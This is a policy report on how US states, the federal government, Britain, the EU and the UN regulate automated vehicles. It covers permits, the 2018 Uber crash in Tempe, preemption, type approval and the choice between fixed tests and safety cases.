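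Waymo applied to the Commission in December 2022 to run its first paid driverless service and received approval in August 2023, for San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Opponents sued and lost, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. Later expansions needed only staff approval, but could still take months. In November 2025, the DMV approved a new vehicle and service in more of Northern and Southern California. The Commission's staff approved the matching safety plan nine months later, after asking Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

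Nuro, which has nearly 100 engineering vehicles, holds a DMV permit to test with nobody at the wheel and the Commission's permission to carry passengers with a safety driver, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Neither allows it to charge for rides.

Some of the paperwork has little to do with safety. Zoox had to ask the Commission for exemptions from inspections of windshield wipers, mirrors and a speedometer because its robotaxi has none of them. In September, the commissioner circulated a draft, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), which proposed that companies should no longer need an exemption for equipment the law does not require them to install.

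#### What the test miles can show

The mileage requirements are far too small to prove that a vehicle is safe. Human drivers in the United States cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 0.04 per 50,000 miles. If injuries occur independently, a vehicle ten times as dangerous would still have a 68 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

The 50,000 miles with a test driver prove even less, because the driver prevents many of the crashes that would have counted as evidence. They are more useful as a record of failures, since the company must report every time its system failed and the driver had to take over, and officials can compare those failures with the safety case. California's decision therefore depends mostly on documents and on whether the DMV has people who can judge them. The rules let the DMV consult outside experts.

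California's April rules ended the state's ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, but set a stricter test for them than for lighter vehicles. Their makers must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the company files the same reports for that driving. A truck ten times as dangerous as the average vehicle would have about a 2 per cent chance of driving 500,000 miles without an injury.

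### Arizona and the death in Tempe

Arizona requires much less. A company can test there with a person in the driver's seat without a special permit. To test without that person, it must send the state a plan for dealing with the police and a signed statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely if it fails. The state sets no minimum mileage and does not have to approve a safety case. Texas had similarly light rules until a 2025 law required companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless operation. That authorisation still depends largely on the companies' own statements.

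Arizona's approach attracted Uber, which tested automated Volvos in Tempe. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue orders, published its findings in November 2019.

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Hard braking from that speed takes about three seconds, so there was time to stop. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not identify that she was crossing its path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle pedestrians outside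 crossings.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms had been making the cars brake sharply. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with the factory system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

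The test driver was supposed to make up for all of this, but she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, and traced both to the company's inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight also contributed.

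Its recommendations were aimed at both levels of government:

- **NHTSA** should require every company that tests on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and should evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, including how it keeps test drivers attentive.
- **Arizona** should require an application that explains how the company will manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and should have a group of experts review it before granting a permit.
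- **The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators**, which represents state licensing agencies, should tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.

Uber changed the most after the crash. It stopped testing for nine months, then resumed with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking left on. It sold its self-driving business to Aurora at the end of 2020. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash, but the law the state passed in 2021 did not create the expert review.

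NHTSA left the self-assessments voluntary. In December 2024 it proposed a national programme for reviewing automated vehicles, which was also voluntary. Clark and colleagues report that the proposal has not advanced since the change of administration.

The motor vehicle administrators took up the Board's idea. Their 2024 guidelines recommend that each state appoint a lead agency, require permits and set up a committee to review testing applications. California now asks for a safety management system with the same four parts that the Board had recommended to Uber: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. An official who had asked Uber for a description of such a system in 2017 would have had a good chance of noticing that one person was monitoring the car for hours without any oversight.

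### What advisers told the states

RAND's guide for policymakers advised states not to regulate too early. It argued that aggressive intervention would probably do more harm than good while the technology was changing so quickly, and that conflicting state rules could slow its development. This was reasonable advice about vehicle design in 2014, when nobody knew which sensors or software would work. It is a weaker argument against test permits, because a state can ask how a company supervises its drivers without knowing how the technology will develop.

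Within two years, the federal government moved from detailed advice on test permits to a lighter approach. Its 2016 policy included a model for states in which a company applied to a lead agency for permission to test and showed that it could pay $5 million in damages. In its 2017 guidance, the U.S. Department of Transportation told state legislatures they did not need to turn its voluntary advice into law, and asked them to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems to federal regulators. AV 3.0, issued seven months after the Tempe crash, urged states to remove unnecessary barriers. It also described a staged path from early road tests, through wider testing, to limited and then full deployment, but did not tell states to enforce those stages with permits.

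The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, concentrated on the police and the public in *Preparing for Automated Vehicles* (2018). It gave advice on matters such as how an officer recognises an automated vehicle, stops it and investigates a crash, and how states should teach drivers what their cars can and cannot do. This advice is useful whatever a state decides about permits, but it deals mostly with vehicles already on the road. A state that followed only this report could still have missed Uber's problems.

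The District of Columbia's 2026 review is the most cautious of these documents about allowing vehicles on the road, although it leaves recommendations to a later report. The studies it summarises favour small pilots that start in a limited area with human safety drivers, and structured safety cases like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. Clark and colleagues chose Pennsylvania, Ohio and California as models the District might copy, and set aside Arizona and Texas as "fairly hands off". Their California chapter describes the 2025 draft of the rules, so readers in the District should use the version adopted in April.

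The District has not yet acted on this research. Companies can test automated vehicles in the District but cannot run a commercial service. In November 2026, council members postponed a vote on a bill to allow deployment after arguments over lost jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

### Britain's pilots

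Britain has no special permit for testing with a safety driver. A company can test under ordinary traffic law if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured. The government also advises companies, in a non-binding code of practice, to prepare a safety case and talk to local authorities. This system is closer to Arizona's than to California's. Baidu and Lyft, which began robotaxi tests in London in July 2026, did not need an equivalent of California's permit for testing with a safety driver.

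The controls apply when a company wants to carry the public without a driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for automated passenger services, which replaces the taxi, private hire and bus rules that assume somebody is driving. In June 2025 ministers decided to implement this part of the Act early, so that small commercial pilots could start from spring 2026, more than a year before the rest of the system. The permit can cover a vehicle that is still on trial, so a British company could sell rides while still developing its system. California forbids this.

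British local authorities also have more power than Californian cities, which can object to a pilot but cannot stop it. If the service resembles a taxi, the government cannot grant a permit without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult the emergency services and the authorities that manage the roads, and consider whether the service will help people learn how to design such vehicles for older and disabled passengers.

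### Who regulates the driver when the driver is software

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and left the regulation of drivers to the states. NHTSA sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements, while cities manage kerbs and much of the street. An ADS is equipment that also does the driver's job, so both the federal government and the states have a claim to regulate it.

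The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 only partly settles which government can permit testing. Where a federal standard is in effect, a state cannot keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, so it cannot set its own stopping distances for new cars. NHTSA has no standard yet for how competently an ADS drives, so a state rule on that subject has no federal standard to conflict with. A company could still argue in court that a state's testing permit amounts to a vehicle standard.

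Federal law could therefore displace state law, which is called preemption, without a new Act of Congress. The competence standards NHTSA is now planning would override different state standards on the same aspects of performance as soon as they took effect. They would not automatically displace state rules about licensing, insurance or which streets a truck may use.

States differ widely in what they allow. As of about June 2023, 23 states permitted deployment, three of them only for commercial vehicles, while ten states and the District of Columbia permitted only testing, according to a table that Clark and colleagues reproduce. Several states, including Texas, had barred their cities from regulating automated vehicles, so state preemption of local rules is already common.

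### The case for one national rule

Long-distance trucking is the best argument for a national rule. A truck from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses New Mexico, Arizona and California. In the 2023 table, New Mexico allowed only testing, and California barred heavy automated trucks altogether until April 2026. The same truck with the same software could have been legal in Dallas and illegal in Los Angeles. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as companies move from testing to deployment, so the differences between states may persist.

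States could solve much of this by recognising one another's decisions. The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model law that a national body of state law commissioners drafted in 2019, provides a way to do this. A company declares itself the "automated driving provider" for certain vehicles and becomes their legal driver, so it gets the ticket if one of them runs a red light. A state registers an automated vehicle only if the vehicle has a recognised provider, and states that adopt the law can accept each other's providers. But most of the benefits depend on many states adopting the same text, and states have taken up its provisions unevenly.

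Under the US system of self-certification, NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, and its proposed review programme has stalled. If Congress removed the states' powers now, companies would judge their own driving software until NHTSA finished its standards. Supporters of a national rule also say it makes little sense for fifty agencies to review the same software, especially when small states cannot hire the engineers to do it, but this argument is unpersuasive while no federal agency does the review.

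### The case for state and city control

States and cities argue that they deal with the consequences when a vehicle stops in the wrong place. Robotaxis malfunctioned during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on July 4 brought further scrutiny. A national crash rate might not reveal this kind of problem, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

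When Waymo applied to expand, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System formally argued that local governments should have a say in whether the service came to their area. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and said that Waymo would harm the taxis it regulates. Waymo replied that the Commission had already refused to give cities a veto, because that would create a patchwork of local rules.

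The Commission's staff set the protest aside without deciding whether San Diego was right. They could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They said road safety was a matter for the DMV and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. This division is legally clear, but it leaves a transit agency with no one who can consider its whole complaint before the cars arrive.

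The drawbacks of a city veto are that one refusal could split a service area in a region with dozens of small cities, and that a council might refuse in order to protect local taxi firms. California's emergency zones are a more promising compromise. A fire chief in any city can clear the cars from a dangerous area in minutes, but cannot keep them out permanently just because the council dislikes them. The rules do much less to help a transit agency whose tracks are blocked when there is no emergency.

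San Francisco's leaders have also asked for a federal rule. In July 2026 they backed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a House bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A national rule can be stricter than a lax state rule, such as Arizona's in 2018. In a preemption bill, the standard that would replace state rules and the date it would take effect matter more than which level of government sets it.

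It makes sense to set standards for driving competence nationally, because the same software drives the car in every state. Street closures, emergency scenes and hours of operation vary by place, and local officials know more about them. States have good reason to keep reviewing safety cases until a federal standard for driving exists.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress has come close to passing a national law once. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. The Senate's companion bill, the AV START Act, failed in 2018 without a floor vote. Some senators thought its safety requirements were too weak, and the Tempe crash had made that objection harder to dismiss.

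Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the 2017 bill, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 that would again limit state regulation, and a House subcommittee sent it to the full committee that month. In their April 2026 review, Clark and colleagues describe the federal framework as incomplete, with several proposals still not enacted. They warn that broad preemption could stop local agencies from dealing with practical problems on their streets.

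The administration's position has also shifted. When NHTSA released its framework in April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would bring the country closer to a single national standard. The department's September 2026 strategy, *America Leads*, keeps the traditional division of powers between the federal government and the states. Its goal of smoother interstate travel does not require Congress to take powers from the states.

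### What states can do about private incentives

States and cities also have tools unrelated to vehicle safety. *Advancing Automated and Connected Vehicles* (Zmud, Goodin and colleagues, 2017; NCHRP Report 845) starts from a gap between what buyers and manufacturers want and what the public needs. A car buyer pays for comfort and convenience but not for the delay and pollution the car causes other people, which economists call externalities.

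The researchers listed the likely effects of automated and connected vehicles on society and compared them with the factors that drive private decisions. Where the two did not match, they looked for ways state or local governments could bring them closer. They then met with the project's oversight panel to pick the most promising ideas, and evaluated 18 of them in depth.

A companion briefing from the National Academies groups the strategies by aim. Four aim to reduce safety risks, including laws to permit testing. Six encourage people to share vehicles, two deal with insurance, and six aim to influence what people buy and how they use it. The briefing assesses how well each strategy works, whether its benefits exceed its costs, whether the public would accept it and how hard it would be to run. It also covers which level of government should act and the possible obstacles. Two of the strategies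 are worked through here with invented figures to show how the method works.

**Road use pricing.** A commuter with an automated car lives ten miles from the office, where parking costs $15 a day. The car can drive home empty and come back in the evening, which adds 20 miles at 30 cents a mile, or $6, and saves the commuter $9. But if each of those miles causes other drivers 60 cents' worth of delay, the empty trips cost those drivers $12. The full cost of the trips is then $18, which is more than the cost of parking.

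A charge of 60 cents a mile on busy roads would make the commuter pay that full cost, so the car would stay in the car park. On quiet roads, an extra mile might cause others only 10 cents' worth of delay. A matching charge there would bring the cost of the empty trips to $8, and the car would still go home, which is the right result because the trips would cost less than the parking. The charge is effective and raises money, but it is likely to be unpopular and could weigh heavily on low-paid workers who cannot change their hours.

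**Subsidies for shared rides.** Two strangers want to make similar five-mile trips by robotaxi. Riding alone costs each of them $12. Sharing would cost each $9, but each would pay $4 to avoid the detour and the company. Sharing therefore effectively costs each of them $13, so both ride alone. The second car costs other road users $3 in delay, or 60 cents a mile. If the two shared, they would be $2 worse off in total, and other road users would be $3 better off.

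A subsidy of $1.50 per person would lower the cost of sharing to $11.50, so both would share. The public would spend $3 and avoid $3 of delay. A subsidy would probably be more popular than a charge, but it is easier to waste. If one of the two would otherwise have taken the bus, the subsidy would not remove a car from the road, and the bus would lose a fare.

The road charge would also solve the second problem. It would add $3 to each car's trip, so a solo ride would cost $15 and a shared one $14.50, and the two strangers would share without a subsidy. A city that can win support for road pricing may therefore need fewer of the other strategies. Without that support, it may have to settle for subsidies. The charge must reflect local traffic, so a single national price would suit few places. A preemption law limited to the design and performance of vehicles would leave this choice to states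 and cities.

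## Safety standards and approval before deployment

Permits and street rules govern what a company may do with its vehicles in one state or city. Older laws determine whether it may sell or register them at all, but legislators wrote those laws to regulate machinery, not a driver's judgement. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Most other car-making countries require official approval first, and Britain is adding a separate decision about whether an approved vehicle can drive itself.

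### Who has to show what

A company that sells a car in the United States certifies that the car meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. NHTSA does not inspect the car before it is sold, though it can buy one later, test it and order a recall if it fails. This works because the standards set out tests with measurable results, so two competent laboratories should get the same answer. In one test under the brake standard for light vehicles, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must stop within 70 metres, with the driver applying no more than 500 newtons of force to the pedal.

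None of the standards covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company that adds an ADS to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore has nothing extra to certify, and the car can be used on public roads without any federal official having assessed its driving.

State rules may then be the only check before deployment, and some states check very little. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine states and the District of Columbia. In Georgia and North Carolina, a vehicle that complies with federal standards and state traffic law needs only registration and insurance. A driverless car could therefore start operating in Georgia without any public body having examined how it drives. Washington's requirements resemble Arizona's, while Pennsylvania, California, Texas and the District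 require a permit.

Under type approval, the manufacturer applies to an authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, examines the design and tests samples. If the authority approves the design, the manufacturer can produce vehicles to it, and the authority checks that production still matches what it approved. An approval from one European Union country is valid in the others.

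The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers and authorities needed common parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a company's safety concept and simulation results. EU authorities therefore assess how a vehicle drives as well as components such as its brakes.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Britain approves automated vehicles in two stages. A vehicle first needs type approval, which covers technical and environmental standards, and then authorisation to drive without a human. To decide on authorisation, the Secretary of State applies a statutory self-driving test. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally.

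The two stages come from a joint report by the English and Scottish Law Commissions. The report proposed that a vehicle could pass the first stage through either the usual whole-vehicle approval or a new domestic approval for automated vehicles. The Commissions wanted officials to approve the complete vehicle, not an automated driving system alone, because the same software may perform differently with other brakes or sensors.

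British authorisation also requires a company to take responsibility. A UK government policy paper calls this company the authorised self-driving entity, which could be the vehicle's maker, a software designer or a joint venture between the two. Officials check its reputation and finances. A car that passes type approval without being authorised can still go on sale, but its owner has to drive it.

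| | US self-certification | Type approval | British authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The manufacturer | An approval authority | The Secretary of State, after type approval |
| What the company must show | The vehicle meets each federal standard | The vehicle and its ADS meet the technical rules | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a fit company is responsible for it |
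| Who judges the driving | Nobody at federal level | The authority and its testers | Officials, guided by the safety principles |
| When | Before sale | Before sale | Before anyone uses the self-driving feature |

### What the UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The rules come in two legal forms with largely the same technical content. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as supporters.

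Almost all of the rules' requirements for the driving itself are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, quotes several. For instance, the ADS must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, and must try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The draft gave no stopping distance or reaction time. A manufacturer has to use its safety management system, tests and safety case to persuade an assessor that the ADS meets the requirements.

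**The safety management system** covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to retirement. If a test car brakes late for a cyclist, for example, the system should determine who investigates, who can hold back the next software release, and how the company will know that the correction worked. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check periodically that people follow these procedures. They should find failures such as Uber's lack of supervision of its test drivers in Tempe. The reasoning for these audits is that no assessor can examine every situation an automated driving system will meet, but a company that handles its known failures badly will probably handle unknown ones badly too.

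Tests must combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation can run a situation thousands of times with small changes, but it may misrepresent tyres or sensors, so manufacturers have to show that their simulations are credible. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), required them to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. Closed tracks use real tyres and sensors but allow far fewer runs, and public roads add events that test designers did not anticipate.

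Much of the practical detail is in a guidance document that adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the proposals made while the document was being drafted. The European Commission suggested judging test coverage by the driving environment, the behaviours needed, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and noted that no single one was enough. It also wanted the people who try out the system to resemble its likely users and to include non-engineers. SAE proposed that if an ADS helps to cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has found and addressed the root cause.

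A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. The manufacturer has to define that domain by geography, road type, speed limit, weather, light and traffic. The assessor checks the case for gaps and can run confirmatory tests, which may include simulations and tests of how the vehicle behaves outside the domain. The manufacturer must also have a data recorder and a process for reporting problems after launch.

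According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Much is still open to interpretation. The same document records that in May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some others asked whether an automated driving system would then have to respond to insects.

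#### One set of requirements, two legal effects

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement between countries that use type approval or accept its results. A country that applies the regulation must recognise approvals that other participants grant under it, so a manufacturer approved in Japan should not have to repeat the process in Germany.

The regulation is not yet in force, and the treaty procedure takes longer than the roughly one month UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July giving the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, it won't bind a country that has objected or given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

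Recognition also means that a country may have to trust assessors it did not choose. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the required expertise applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and the British representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. This avoids doing the work twice, which is the point of recognition, but a weak authority in one country could let a poor vehicle into all the others. Approval does not settle questions of traffic law either, so a vehicle that Britain accepted under Regulation 185 would still need British authorisation before it could drive itself there.

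Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement. The United States joined that agreement, which does not require type approval or mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into national law. A party that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

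The UN vote therefore places no new duty on American manufacturers. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence what American officials regard as credible evidence. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, cites a US rule from December 2024 as a precedent for partial adoption. That rule took performance concepts from the global regulation on electric vehicle safety but kept self-certification.

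China's representative said in January that its national rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July, which will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A company that satisfies the UN rules may still have to meet additional requirements before it can sell in China.

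### The American route

#### From self-assessments to AV STEP

The 2017 federal guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, asked companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. It listed twelve subjects, including the operational design domain, the response to failures, cybersecurity and what the vehicle does after a crash. A company could describe its approach to each in whatever detail it chose. The assessments did not need NHTSA's approval, and a company that did not publish one could continue testing. Fewer than twenty companies had published one by the time the National Transportation Safety Board reported on the Tempe crash two years later.

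Some of the self-assessments explain a company's methods well. They cover the same subjects as a safety case, but nobody outside the company had to see the evidence or test the argument, so a reader could not tell from a well-written assessment whether the developer had been careful.

NHTSA first tried to develop a stricter approach in December 2020. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define, assess and manage the safety of an automated driving system objectively. It was only an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, and no standard followed.

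The proposed ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP, came closest to official review. NHTSA announced it in December 2024 and formally published it on 15 January 2025. An independent assessor would have examined the safety case and safety management system of each company that chose to join, and the company would have given NHTSA regular data in return for a simpler path to exemptions.

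AV STEP is still a proposal. NHTSA has not issued a final rule, and its July 2026 package does not mention the programme. The agency's March 2026 report to Congress does not mention it either, but that report listed only rulemakings whose status had changed (NHTSA, 2026), so the omission does not show that NHTSA has dropped the idea. Companies cannot apply to join, and policymakers should not count AV STEP as an existing safeguard.

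#### Standards written for a human driver

Vehicles without manual controls can fail standards that have nothing to do with how well they drive. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that reviewed 81 federal standards to see how each applies to unconventional designs. Many of the standards refer to the driver's seating position or require the tester to operate a control that these vehicles don't have.

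In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to remove the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The requirement remains in force until the agency issues a final rule, although Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes the change sound final. Under the proposal, the vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but testers would use a different procedure to measure them. Automated vehicles with manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement.

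The lighting standard is at an earlier stage. It assumes that a person in a known position will switch on the lamps and see the dashboard indicators. NHTSA's July package, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, listed lights among the standards the agency intended to update, alongside mirrors and electronic stability control. NHTSA had already published proposals on brakes, gear shifting, windshield wiping and defrosting, and tyre placards. The UN forum made the equivalent changes faster, adopting amendments to about 90 regulations in the same week as the new ADS rules.

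These changes are sensible, since a car with cameras and no driver doesn't need mirrors. But they are easy to mistake for safety approval. The revised brake standard would show that a vehicle can stop when its software applies the brakes, but not that the software will apply them when a child runs into the road.

#### Exemptions and the limit of 2,500

Until the standards change, a company can ask for a temporary exemption. One common way to qualify is to show that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. NHTSA invites public comments before it decides. An exemption of this kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months and lasts up to two years, after which the company can apply for renewal.

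Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020, for a small delivery van with no room for people. NHTSA opened its demonstration exemptions to American-built vehicles in August 2025 and gave Zoox the first, which covered all its purpose-built vehicles on public roads but not commercial service. A second exemption, granted in July 2026, allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. A companion rule lets NHTSA extend commercial exemptions to vehicles built before the exemption was granted, so a company need not scrap its test fleet.

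The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year made sense for a manufacturer trying out an unusual headlamp, but it suits robotaxis poorly because it depends on the car's equipment rather than the quality of its driving software. It applies to a car without pedals even if the software is excellent, and a company can avoid it by putting mediocre software in ordinary cars.

Because Zoox needed an exemption, NHTSA could attach what it calls an "enhanced, adaptable oversight structure" to its approval. The agency could not do this with operators whose robotaxis have steering wheels, since they did not need exemptions. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has revised the standards. If that happens before it has a standard for driving competence, a company like Zoox will be able to launch a new model with less federal scrutiny than it gets now.

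#### The planned tests of competence

Jonathan Morrison, who has led NHTSA since September 2025, wants to close that gap with a binding standard. In a July interview, he said the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Competencies might include stopping for a school bus or passing through roadworks. He aims to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029.

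That timetable is optimistic, because in September the agency had not yet published even its advance notice and most of the rulemaking process still lay ahead. The research may also be late. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, run with an affiliate of SAE, to gather data for the standards. Counted from July 2026, those three years end about six months after the deadline, so the agency would have to write the rule from interim results.

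NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter. In October it told other governments that possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and behavioural competencies, and that comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The United States may therefore require tests but leave safety cases voluntary.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

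A regulator can examine a hazard with a fixed test or through a safety case. One such hazard is a person stepping out from behind a van at the kerb, into the path of an automated car, on a street with a 30-mile-an-hour limit.

NHTSA already has a fixed test of this type. In its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which is not yet compulsory, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars and the vehicle must not touch it. In a hypothetical version for an ADS, the car approaches at 30 miles an hour on a dry road and the dummy comes into view 20 metres ahead. The car passes if it avoids the dummy.

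Suppose the ADS needs half a second to react and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, or by 5 on a wet road. The distance it needs is

d = 0.5v + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed in metres per second and a is the rate at which it slows. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, that comes to 19.5 metres on a dry road. The car passes with half a metre to spare. Small changes to the situation give very different results if the pedestrian stays in the car's path:

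| Approach speed | Road | Pedestrian appears at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | Dry | 20 m | Stops in time |
| 30 mph | Wet | 20 m | Hits at 15 mph |
| 30 mph | Dry | 15 m | Hits at 18 mph |
| 20 mph | Dry | 15 m | Stops with about 5 m to spare |
| 20 mph | Wet | 15 m | Stops with about 2.5 m to spare |

The approach speed matters most, but the fixed test doesn't let the ADS choose it. A careful driver who cannot see past a van slows down before anyone appears. If the tester holds the car at 30 until the dummy moves, a system that would have slowed gets no credit, and one that never slows can still pass. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly criticised the draft EU rules for requiring anticipatory driving without explicitly assessing it.

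A better test would set the speed limit and let the ADS choose its own speed. The regulator would also have to decide how slow is too slow, because a car that crawls past every parked vehicle holds up the traffic behind it. Even then, the test would cover only one street. Five sight distances, four kinds of pedestrian, three levels of light, three road surfaces and five speed limits make 900 combinations. At one run an hour, 40 hours a week, a track would need more than five months to test each combination once.

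In a safety case, the manufacturer starts with a claim about the hazard as a whole, for example that the risk to people who emerge from behind parked vehicles is not unreasonable on the streets it serves. It supports this with smaller claims:

- The ADS slows down when a parked vehicle limits its view.
- It recognises a person from a visible head or pair of feet.
- It brakes hard enough on every surface in its domain.
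- It notices when dirt blocks a sensor, and slows or stops.

Simulation can cover all 900 combinations and many thousands of intermediate ones. Track tests show whether the simulated car brakes like the real one, and logs from public roads show how often people step into the road, and at what distance.

The assessor then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a fleet might pass parked vans 10 million times a year, and someone might step out close in front of a car on 50 of those occasions. If simulations predict that the car will hit the person 2 per cent of the time, the assessor would expect one collision a year. But even simulations that run correctly could underestimate the risk if the manufacturer assumed that people usually appear at least 15 metres ahead, when many near schools appear within ten. If the true collision rate in these encounters is 20 per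 cent, there will be ten collisions a year.

A good assessor would ask where the 15-metre figure came from. They might also pick a wet-road case to repeat on the track without warning the manufacturer. If the real car stopped three metres further on than the simulated one, they would have reason to doubt every simulated run on a wet surface. An inexperienced assessor, or one who could not get the road logs, might accept the 2 per cent figure.

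### Certainty against coverage

Morrison argues for fixed tests because a standard must be objective so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and in 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a crash protection standard because it described the test dummy too loosely for the results to be reliable. A company that certifies its own vehicles also needs to know what it is certifying, and it can't honestly declare that an assessor would find its risks reasonable.

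The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected to much of its wording. It told NHTSA that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver", and that no vehicle can meet an absolute rule against causing collisions because sensors have limits and other people are unpredictable. It also objected to the detailed requirements for simulation, some of which cover staff qualifications. It argued that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers only add their own subjective judgement.

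The Alliance is right to object to the absolute rule, but its alternative is less convincing. It asks NHTSA to apply a standard of unreasonable risk to collisions and traffic rules. That standard is fairer to manufacturers, but it is no easier to measure than careful driving, and a company could not certify compliance by running a test.

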